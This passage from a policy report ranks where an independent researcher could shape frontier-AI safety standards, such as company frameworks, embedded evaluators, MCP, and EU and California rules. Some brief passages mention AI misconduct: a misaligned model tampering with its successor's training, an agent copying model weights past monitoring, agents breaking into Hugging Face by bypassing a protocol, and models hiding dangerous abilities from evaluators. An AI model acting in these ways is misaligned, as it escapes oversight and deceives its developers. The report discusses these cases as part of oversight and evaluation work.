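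## Specifications written outside the formal bodies

Two governments could exchange incident reports without waiting for ISO/IEC 25870, which may not reach its final vote until July 2029. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum published a brief on incident reporting in May 2026, according to its *Publications* page.

Private texts often become the rule in practice. A company or group of evaluators writes down what it already does, and others copy the text because there is no alternative. When a committee or legislature later needs wording, it starts from what people already use.

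In the formula, these specifications tend to have a high F, because their authors already follow them, and a high P, because later texts borrow from them. B is often low, because a specification that describes existing practice changes little. M depends mostly on whether an outsider can reach the few people who write them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists four areas of work: biology, cyberattacks, AI security and safety frameworks. The Forum draws on its members' expertise and has no equivalent of the public enquiry held on a European standard.

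Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports, on capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cyber risks. The report on outside assessment, part of the Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series, distinguishes three jobs an assessor can do: check the company's own tests and reasoning, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

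This distinction would be useful in a standard. A developer might announce that outside biologists helped test its new model. But if the biologists only wrote questions that the company's staff couldn't write, nobody outside the company checked its conclusion. A clause requiring developers to state which job each assessor did would take developers almost no effort to follow, and an auditor could easily check it.

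The Forum presents these reports as accounts of current and emerging practice, not as standards. It invites expert feedback and plans a further publication that relates its terms to existing standards on testing and accreditation. Someone who knows ISO's vocabulary could offer to help with that publication.

The reports may also reach a formal standard through NIST. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (September 2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI to its planned testing standard, and cited four of the Forum's reports as accounts of the relevant practices. If NIST agrees, a sentence from a Forum report could end up in an ISO proposal, so a researcher with a good clause should send it to both the Forum and NIST.

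### Where the safety frameworks differ

Twelve major developers had published safety frameworks by April 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In most of these frameworks, the company sets thresholds for severe risks, tests its models against them and adds safeguards when a model crosses one.

The thresholds come in two types. A model reaches a capability threshold when it can do a certain task, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It reaches an outcome threshold when it would make a particular disaster substantially more likely. Outcome thresholds are closer to what people care about but harder to test, because they also depend on what criminals could do without the model.

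Companies also disagree about which risks belong in a framework. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The EU's code of practice includes manipulation, so companies that signed it have to assess that risk even if their own frameworks omit it.

Each company owns its framework and can change it alone. An outsider has no formal way to influence it and needs a contact on the safety team, or published evidence that the team can't easily ignore. Asking for a commitment that a competitor has already made probably helps, because the company then can't argue that the commitment is impractical.

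### From a company policy to state law

The safety framework itself started as a private text and became a legal duty:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| July 2025 | The EU's code of practice makes a framework its first safety commitment |
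| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| November 2026 | Australia's government announces plans for a similar duty |

The idea took a little over 27 months to gain legal force in California, over a year less than EN 18286 took to go from request to citation.

The Seoul promise shows that governments had taken up the idea before they legislated, and SB 53 requires something that several large developers were already doing. However, the dates alone don't prove that lawmakers copied the companies.

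California made the format compulsory and left the thresholds to each company. We would expect this if law follows private practice, since the companies agreed on the steps but not on the thresholds. An expert who wants a safeguard to become law should therefore try to get several developers to adopt it first, even if their wording differs slightly.

Australia's planned rules for frontier AI may still be open to influence. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government wants frontier AI companies to publish frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. The government has not yet settled thresholds, definitions or penalties, and the law firm expects further consultation.

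### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, explains what such tests miss in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal that.

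The two companies have since given evaluators quite different terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026 |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months from Apollo; six weeks for Transluce's pilot |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams have | What each agreed assessment needs, such as source code and training data |
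| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; conversations mainly with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risk | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Knowing that a company works with outside evaluators is therefore of little use without knowing their level of access.

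ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception and manipulation.

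Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes restrictions on Slack and on conversations that support his conclusion. These restrictions matter because employees can point evaluators to problems that nobody thought to document.

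OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it wants to help establish best practices. The contracts matter beyond the two companies because whoever writes the first such standard, or the criteria for auditors in California, will probably start from terms that evaluators have already tried.

Outsiders can contribute through the evaluators, some of which have published proposals. METR wants developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising each assessment around the developer's specific safety claims. A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch any agent that tries to copy the model's weights, and the evaluators would try to disprove this. Unlike a general right to inspect, such a claim could go into a standard almost unchanged.

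The teams are small for the job. Apollo's pilot is two years of one person's work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, one security director said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right if an audit means covering the whole company, but six people could thoroughly test a few important claims. That is a good reason to let the evaluators choose the claims.

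### Criteria for evaluators, auditors and agents

Other groups are writing criteria that could apply to any developer. These criteria vary widely in how many people use them and how easily outsiders can take part in writing them.

| Text | Owner | Who decides | Adoption | How an outsider contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, minimum conditions for outside evaluations | AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations | Its members | Mainly evaluators so far | Work with a member, or join as an evaluator |
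| AI Assurance Levels 1 to 4 | AVERI, a think tank, and its co-authors | The authors | A proposal | Try a level in a pilot audit and publish the problems |
| AIUC-1, certification for AI agents | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and a consortium | The owner, with advice from members | Auditors already offer certificates | Join the consortium |
| AILuminate, a safety benchmark | MLCommons | Working groups | Published results for many language models | Join a working group |

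AEF-1 addresses the conditions under which evaluators work: access, independence and openness about the results. The EU's code is vague on these points, so AEF-1 would be a natural source for the next version. The evaluators who wrote AEF-1 know which restrictions ruin a test, but they also have an interest in rules that only established evaluators can meet.

Government institutes are working on the same problem. In July 2026, their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI expects the guidance to make results easier to compare. If the two texts agree on a minimum level of access, a standards committee will find it hard to call the idea immature.

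*Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI founder Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, proposes a scale of assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale runs from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Level 1 roughly matches today's limited testing, as The Decoder explains, while level 4 would be strong enough to verify a treaty. The researchers recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally.

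A lawmaker could use such a scale without understanding the technical details, for example by requiring level 2 for the largest developers. But companies may advertise a level 1 audit as proof of safety, as they might with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

AIUC-1 is the most commercially advanced of these specifications. According to Resilient Cyber, it has more than 50 safeguards, outside tests every quarter and a certificate that lasts a year. The regular tests and one-year limit partly address the complaint that certificates become outdated when models change. BSI now sells audits against AIUC-1 (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lets certified companies display a mark in its public registry.

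The customers for these certificates are businesses that buy agents, so there is little market pressure to cover training or internal research, and R is low for the most severe risks. Sources also disagree about who owns the text. Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium, attributes it to an "AI Use Case Consortium", so a prospective member should ask who has the final say.

Fortune (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders, so a committee that receives texts from both shouldn't treat them as independent support for more auditing. The funding doesn't discredit AVERI, which doesn't plan to sell audits itself.

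MLCommons is easier to join, and its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 types of hazard, including advice on weapons of mass destruction. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, but not whether an agent with tools could carry out the harmful task. Researchers who prefer to contribute code can also look at PanEval, an open-source evaluation project that accepts work from companies and individuals on equal terms, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval*.

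### Protocols that connect agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread faster than any of these criteria because it saves companies work. It gives AI models a common way to use outside tools and data. For example, a company that wants agents to book its meeting rooms runs an MCP server, which lists the available actions. The agent's software shows the list to the model, the model picks an action, and the software sends the request to the server.

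Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within five months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. By October 2026 the new foundation had 305 member organisations, including banks and software companies (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Submitting a written proposal is a better way to change the protocol than becoming a member of the foundation. The foundation's board controls the budget, but the project's maintainers decide on the technical text, and anyone can submit a proposal if a maintainer agrees to sponsor it. A researcher with working code may therefore have more influence than a company that only pays the membership fee.

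Small changes could matter for safety. In the 2025 versions of MCP, the system for checking permissions was optional, and letting a person refuse the model's actions was recommended ("should") but not required. An expert could propose making both compulsory for high-risk actions, such as deleting files or sending money. Developers of fully automated products would probably object, so the proposal needs to list the high-risk actions clearly.

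A protocol cannot contain an agent that bypasses it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need anyone's permission to use a tool. MCP could limit what an agent does through approved channels and help investigators see what it did there, but the developer still needs a secure test environment.

MCP's permission system uses OAuth, an older internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lets an application use part of someone's account without their password. The IETF charges no membership fee, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The chairs judge whether a group has reached "rough consensus" rather than holding a formal vote. The IETF's groups on OAuth and on the identity of software services are the most relevant to agents.

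Anyone can also publish an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews it. A draft on agent identity therefore doesn't mean that the IETF supports the idea. The draft becomes worth following once a working group adopts it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a community group on agent protocols, which is free to join. Community groups can't issue W3C standards, but a formal working group may later take up their reports. W3C's existing standards for digital credentials could already help an agent prove whom it works for.

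A specification can become a formal standard after it is widely adopted. In 2021, SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a program, became ISO/IEC 5962. If MCP follows the same route, ISO members will be reluctant to change a text that thousands of products already use, so it is better to add safety requirements now.

### Who should write the rules?

The objection to all of this is that companies write rules for themselves. Brundage raises this objection in The Decoder's article on AVERI. At a workshop that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even the embedded evaluators work at companies that chose them, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic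 and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish.

The companies reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge early enough. The Forum points out that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can assess a frontier model rigorously. Formal standards are also developed too slowly to keep up with new models.

This reply is convincing for methods but weak for limits. A company may be the only one that knows how to get the most out of its model in a test, but nobody needs trade secrets to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Embedded evaluators also weaken the reply over time by spreading this knowledge to people who don't work for the developer.

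The next body to watch is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch around the end of 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), but they had not publicly announced a launch by early December. The body would support tests before release, set rules for incident reports and certify auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

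The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, which regulates US brokers. But a government agency must approve most of FINRA's rules, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. The new body would have no such agency above it, and no law would require companies to join. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but the White House order they were counting on failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

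Some competitors fear that the body, which would decide which models count as frontier models, could shut developers of open models out of rule-making. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law. Outsiders could ask the new body to publish its drafts and to reserve board seats for people without ties to its members, and both are easier to get before it launches.

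### Signs of a future standard

Many announcements about AI safety lead nowhere. These signs help to decide whether a private text deserves a row in the inventory:

| What to check | Promising | Probably publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An outsider could show that a company broke it | Any company can claim to meet it |
| Upkeep | A named group publishes new versions | Nobody is responsible after the launch |
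| Use | Rivals follow it or auditors work with it | Only its authors mention it |
| Deadlines | Dates, and someone who checks them | No dates |
| Bad results | Evaluators can publish them | The company must approve every report |
| Reuse | A contract, law or draft standard refers to it | Only news articles refer to it |

MCP does well on upkeep and use. The ten principles that King Charles and representatives of several AI companies presented on 4 December fail on wording. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, one of them is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which any developer could claim to satisfy already.

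The "Paris call" of November 2026 is harder to judge. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to develop and follow common technical standards. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced, and Google and Meta have not signed. The call will matter only if its signatories name a specification to follow or start writing one.

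The White House accord now has deadlines, though it looked like publicity in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company could still set its minimum very low. If the companies publish these standards, a researcher should compare them clause by clause, because whatever all six accept is a likely starting point for the new authority's first rules.

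## Scoring and ranking the processes

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may become one of the most important, but nobody can rank it yet because it has no drafts and no published rules for taking part. Nine other processes have a text, a deadline or both.

Each score below is for one specific change, because the chance of success depends on what the expert asks for. The expert is an independent researcher who knows how to evaluate models, has three days a month for this work and holds no committee seat. The aim is to reduce severe risks from frontier models. The scores are judgements made in early December 2026, and informed people could reasonably disagree with many of them.

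| Process | Change to seek | Main reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's uplift guidance | Evaluators state the smallest uplift that would worry them and whether their study could detect it | Anyone can comment until 22 February, but nobody has to follow the text |
| EU code of practice, 2027 review | Fixed terms of access, time and independence for outside evaluators | Most leading developers signed, though they can refuse a new version |
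| California's criteria for auditors | Auditors try their methods on a model with known dangerous abilities | The agency has a deadline and no settled method, but developers needn't hire these auditors |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A person must approve high-risk actions | Many products use it, but an agent can bypass it |
| ISO/IEC 25870, incident data | A field for incidents during internal use | Companies could easily comply, but the text may arrive late |
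| prEN 18228, risk management | Binding references to the parts on transparency and human oversight | The draft is past enquiry, and the committee may fix this anyway |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, testing | A test for help with weapons, on the version with the fewest safeguards | The draft is open, but few regulators seem likely to use it |
| China's standard on agents | Reliable ways to keep agents inside test environments | It will be mandatory, but foreigners have almost no access |
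| prEN 18283, bias | A new bias test after each major update | It will have strong force but little effect on severe risks |

The next table gives low, central and high values for each term in the formula. A text is "in time" if it is final by the end of 2028. The harm from a bad clause (L) is set equal to the benefit from a good one (B). For h and C, the high value is the unfavourable one.

| Process | T (in time) | M (room to change) | F (force) | R (reach) | P (persistence) | B (benefit) | h (chance of harm) | C (days) |
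|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST uplift | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.4 | 0.15 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 1 / 1.5 / 2 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.3 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 2 / 4 / 8 |
| EU code | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.04 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 1 / 1.5 / 2 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 12 / 20 / 35 |
| California | 0.7 / 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 1.3 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 8 / 15 / 30 |
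| MCP | 0.7 / 0.9 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 1 / 1.4 / 1.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 8 / 15 / 30 |
| 25870 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.25 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 1 / 1.3 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 25 / 40 / 60 |
| 18228 | 0.8 / 0.9 / 0.95 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 1 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
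| 42119-8 | 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | 0.08 / 0.2 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 1 / 1.3 / 1.6 | 0.15 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.3 | 30 / 45 / 70 |
| China, agents | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.005 / 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 1 / 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 20 / 40 / 80 |
| 18283 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 1 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.1 | 10 / 20 / 40 |

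California's persistence can fall below 1 because a federal law might cancel the state's criteria.

### The arithmetic and the ranking

For the EU code, the central values give:

0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.5 × [0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5] ÷ 20 = 0.00088

Multiplying by 10,000 turns this into 8.8 points per day, which is easier to read.

For the code, the result would be 0.25 points if every estimate took its worst value and 121 if every estimate took its best. That range is too wide to be useful, and it overstates the uncertainty because independent errors partly cancel out. The ranges below therefore combine the errors as independent ones, which means taking the logarithm of each error factor, squaring it, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back to a factor. For five estimates that could each be wrong by a factor of two, this gives a combined factor of about 4.7 instead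 of 32.

| Rank | Process | Points per day | Range | Points for the whole job | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NIST uplift | 15.9 | 2.5–58 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | EU code | 8.8 | 2.2–25 | 176 | 20 |
| 3 | California | 7.4 | 1.0–25 | 111 | 15 |
| 4 | MCP | 2.4 | 0.3–9 | 36 | 15 |
| 5 | 25870 | 1.8 | 0.3–6 | 70 | 40 |
| 6 | 18228 | 1.1 | 0.2–5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 42119-8 | 0.8 | 0.1–3 | 37 | 45 |
| 8 | China, agents | 0.4 | 0.1–2 | 15 | 40 |
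| 9 | 18283 | 0.06 | 0.01–0.3 | 1 | 20 |

NIST comes first because the job is small. But a second comment asking for the same sentence would add almost nothing, so a researcher can't spend a year on NIST. The main commitment should therefore be the job that brings the most total points within the days available. Three days a month from December to July gives 24 days, just enough for the NIST comment and the code. Together these are worth 240 points, compared with 175 for NIST and California.

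### Which ranks hold

The same three processes stay at the top when any single estimate moves to its low or high value, although California only just does, since its score drops to 2.5, practically level with MCP, if its force falls to 0.1. The order within the top three is much less secure. The code overtakes NIST if the chance of changing it is 20% instead of 10%, and falls behind California if the chance is 4%. The chances of change are also the weakest estimates in the table, because neither the AI Office nor the Californian agency has a record of revising such texts.

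No single change moves the bias draft from last place. China's standard on agents usually stays eighth, but a 6% chance of influence would lift it to sixth. Doubling its persistence score to reflect China's growing influence would leave it eighth. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported on 25 November that, according to Chinese officials, the EU had adopted an international data-quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, and China plans to adapt another 78 national standards for international use. The officials called the data-quality standard an important basis for assessing conformity with EU requirements, but the EU can adopt a standard without citing it in its Official Journal.

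The code and California both depend on outside evaluators being able to find dangerous abilities, and an error in that assumption could change the ranking more than an error in any single number. If models learn to hide those abilities reliably, both scores fall, and MCP or incident reporting may become the better choice.

### If the aim is to reduce everyday harm

If the expert cares more about unfair hiring software or faulty credit scores than about weapons, R becomes the share of such systems that a text covers, and B becomes the reduction in that kind of harm. The other scores can stay the same.

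| Process | New R | New B | Points per day | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18228, risk management | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 18283, bias | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 25870, incident data | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 | 3 |
| MCP | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |

The other five, including the previous top three, score below 0.2. Risk management leads, as NIST did, because it takes so little time (only two days). The main commitment should be the bias draft, which yields about 70 points in total.

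The bias work may also last longer than one enquiry. The law firm CMS has told clients to expect late changes to the fast-tracked drafts, including the one on bias, followed by early revisions. It also reports that some drafters think the fast track will seriously harm standardisation. An expert who joins now could therefore have more influence on the second edition than on the first.

Incident reporting does fairly well under both aims. It would suit an organisation whose members disagree about which harms matter most.

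### Portfolios for different people

A European researcher with two days a month has 16 days from December to July. A NIST comment would take four of them, leaving 12 for the code, which is just enough on the most optimistic estimate. This researcher should probably skip the top-ranked process and find a co-author for the code.

An American testing group has data from its own evaluations, so its comments should have more influence. If its chance of success rises to 40% at NIST and 30% in California, and its staff can do the Californian work in 10 days, NIST's score becomes 25.5 and California's 22.3. But a group that sells evaluations gains from rules that require them, and it may propose criteria that its competitors can't meet. Doubling California's chance of harm to 0.2 for this reason lowers California's score to 16.7, which is still well above the code's.

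A funder can pay for several people at once. With 150 expert-days, it could cover every process in the ranking except the Chinese standard and the bias draft, for a total of almost 500 points. Finding experts may be harder than paying them. According to ETUC, Commission representatives linked the delays in JTC 21 largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

A multi-year grant would help, because newcomers learn the process slowly. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of the EU-funded project's fellows as convenor for EN 18286. The consumer group ANEC reports in CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to the same standard from the beginning. Both examples suggest that paid experts can help develop an important standard, but neither identifies a clause that changed because of the funding.

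| Actor | Main commitment | Small job | Processes to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher, three days a month | EU code | NIST comment | California; 25870 |
| European researcher, two days a month | EU code, with a co-author | None before July | A new EU standardisation request |
| American testing group | California | NIST comment | 42119-8 |
| Funder | Evaluator requirements for both the EU code and California | NIST comment | The companies' planned standards body; China's standard on agents |

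The funder's main commitment combines two processes because much of the same text would work in both. Reusing it should save some of the 35 days the two would take separately.

### When to score again

| Date | Event | Score to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | Six companies are due to have minimum standards for their internal controls | Add a row if they publish them |
| About 1 February 2027 | The US "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report | California's persistence |
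| 22 February 2027 | NIST's comment period closes | NIST's room to change |
| 28 February 2027 | The EU's standardisation request expires | Reach of JTC 21's work, if a new request covers general-purpose models |
| 30 March 2027 | Forecast publication of the risk management standard | Room to change, for the next edition |
| 1 May 2027 | California's criteria are due | California's room to change and force |
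| July 2027 | The first review of the EU code is due | All the code's scores |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses | Force of the European standards |

Three events with no date yet should each prompt a new score within days: the launch of the companies' standards body, a public draft of China's agent standard, and a Commission consultation on general-purpose models.

### How earlier recommendations turned out

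Cihon's recommendations, from April 2019, are the most specific. He rightly preferred SC 42 to the IEEE. SC 42's ISO/IEC 42001 later became the best-known certifiable AI standard, and California may accept audits against it. No regulator of frontier developers appears to rely on an IEEE standard for AI.

Cihon's choice of documents turned out less well. He thought the most valuable place to work was probably SC 42's trustworthiness group, specifically on its technical report on neural network robustness. CEN and CENELEC later adopted the report, but it contains no requirements for developers. Applying the force criterion would have revealed this weakness at once. But Cihon also valued the work as a way for researchers to gain experience before starting new projects.

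He picked IEEE projects on transparency and on systems that fail safely. His reasons for preferring SC 42 were also reasons to score these projects low on force.

Cihon's less prominent advice has held up better. He suggested that companies or research groups could write a specification and then hand it to a formal body, as Adobe had done with PDF. The UK government's security code reached ETSI in much this way. He also outlined a safety standard that would define high-risk projects and set safeguards for each level of risk, followed by a certification scheme. Companies' safety frameworks now include such definitions and safeguards, though he expected them to come from elsewhere. California and the EU have built rules around these frameworks.

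He couldn't have known which European committee would matter, because CEN and CENELEC only set up JTC 21 in June 2021, according to the European Commission, more than two years after his report. No scoring method can include a process that nobody has started. The three leaders in the present ranking are also new. The oldest, the EU code, dates from July 2025, so this ranking may be badly out of date within a year.

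Later advisers were better at identifying which processes would have force. In his comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, Cihon recommended giving priority to CEN and CENELEC, and one of their standards became the first to gain legal effect under the AI Act. That standard would score low on reach, however, because it barely touches the training of frontier models. Another commenter pointed to researchers who were trying to add severe risks to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework while it was a draft. In hindsight, the framework was a good choice, since Texas law now gives companies a defence for following NIST's guidance, but nobody has shown how much the researchers changed it.

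The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning Signal from Noise* (2023) advised Canada to start with the major standards bodies in the United States and the EU. The advice was sound but too broad for someone choosing one working group. Scoring individual drafts on cost and on how much they could still change would have forced a choice between them.

Brookings (2024) warned that government engagement could undermine the research-driven, bottom-up features that make standardisation effective. By 2026, governments had started or commissioned many of the texts with the most force. The warning could still be right, because a text with great force can contain bad requirements.

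Forecasts of timing did better than choices of documents. Adam Leon Smith expected the AI Act standards to be adopted no earlier than 2026, with some drafts open for comment in 2025, and both predictions came true for EN 18286. He also said that the Act included requirements that existing international work didn't cover, which partly explains why SC 42's texts couldn't simply become European law.

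A few recommendations are too small a sample to show how reliable such rankings are, and hindsight makes the missed criteria look more obvious than they were. Still, the recommendations were mostly good on institutions and poor on individual documents. That is a reason to trust a gap between groups of processes more than the difference between second and third place.

### Common errors

People often rank processes by the publisher's prestige. One sign of this is that the reasons given for the scores describe the publisher ("ISO is respected worldwide") and never mention a clause of the standard. ISO's draft on testing ranks seventh here despite ISO's reputation, because few developers would have to follow it.

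Scoring a body by the number of its standards is a related mistake. A ranking contains this mistake if a body's score rises when someone adds an unrelated project to its work programme.

An expert who joins after members have fixed the scope may not realise that a first proposal falls outside it until the group rejects the proposal. The expert can catch this earlier by comparing the proposed clause with the published scope. For example, a clause on testing whether an agent can break into a server probably falls outside part 8 of the testing series, so its room-to-change score should be close to zero, even though the draft is open.

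The nine jobs in the ranking would take 201 days in total, or more than five and a half years at three days a month. Anyone who plans to "engage with" all nine has ignored how long the work would take and has not yet chosen among them.

The hardest error to spot is scoring the same advantage twice. The evaluator requirements in the EU code might become a harmonised standard, and the code's persistence score of 1.5 already allows for this. Someone who also raised its force score from 0.6 to 0.8 because of that future standard would lift the total from 8.8 to 11.8 points without any new evidence. Writing a separate reason for every score makes this error easier to notice, because an advantage counted twice appears as the same reason in two columns.
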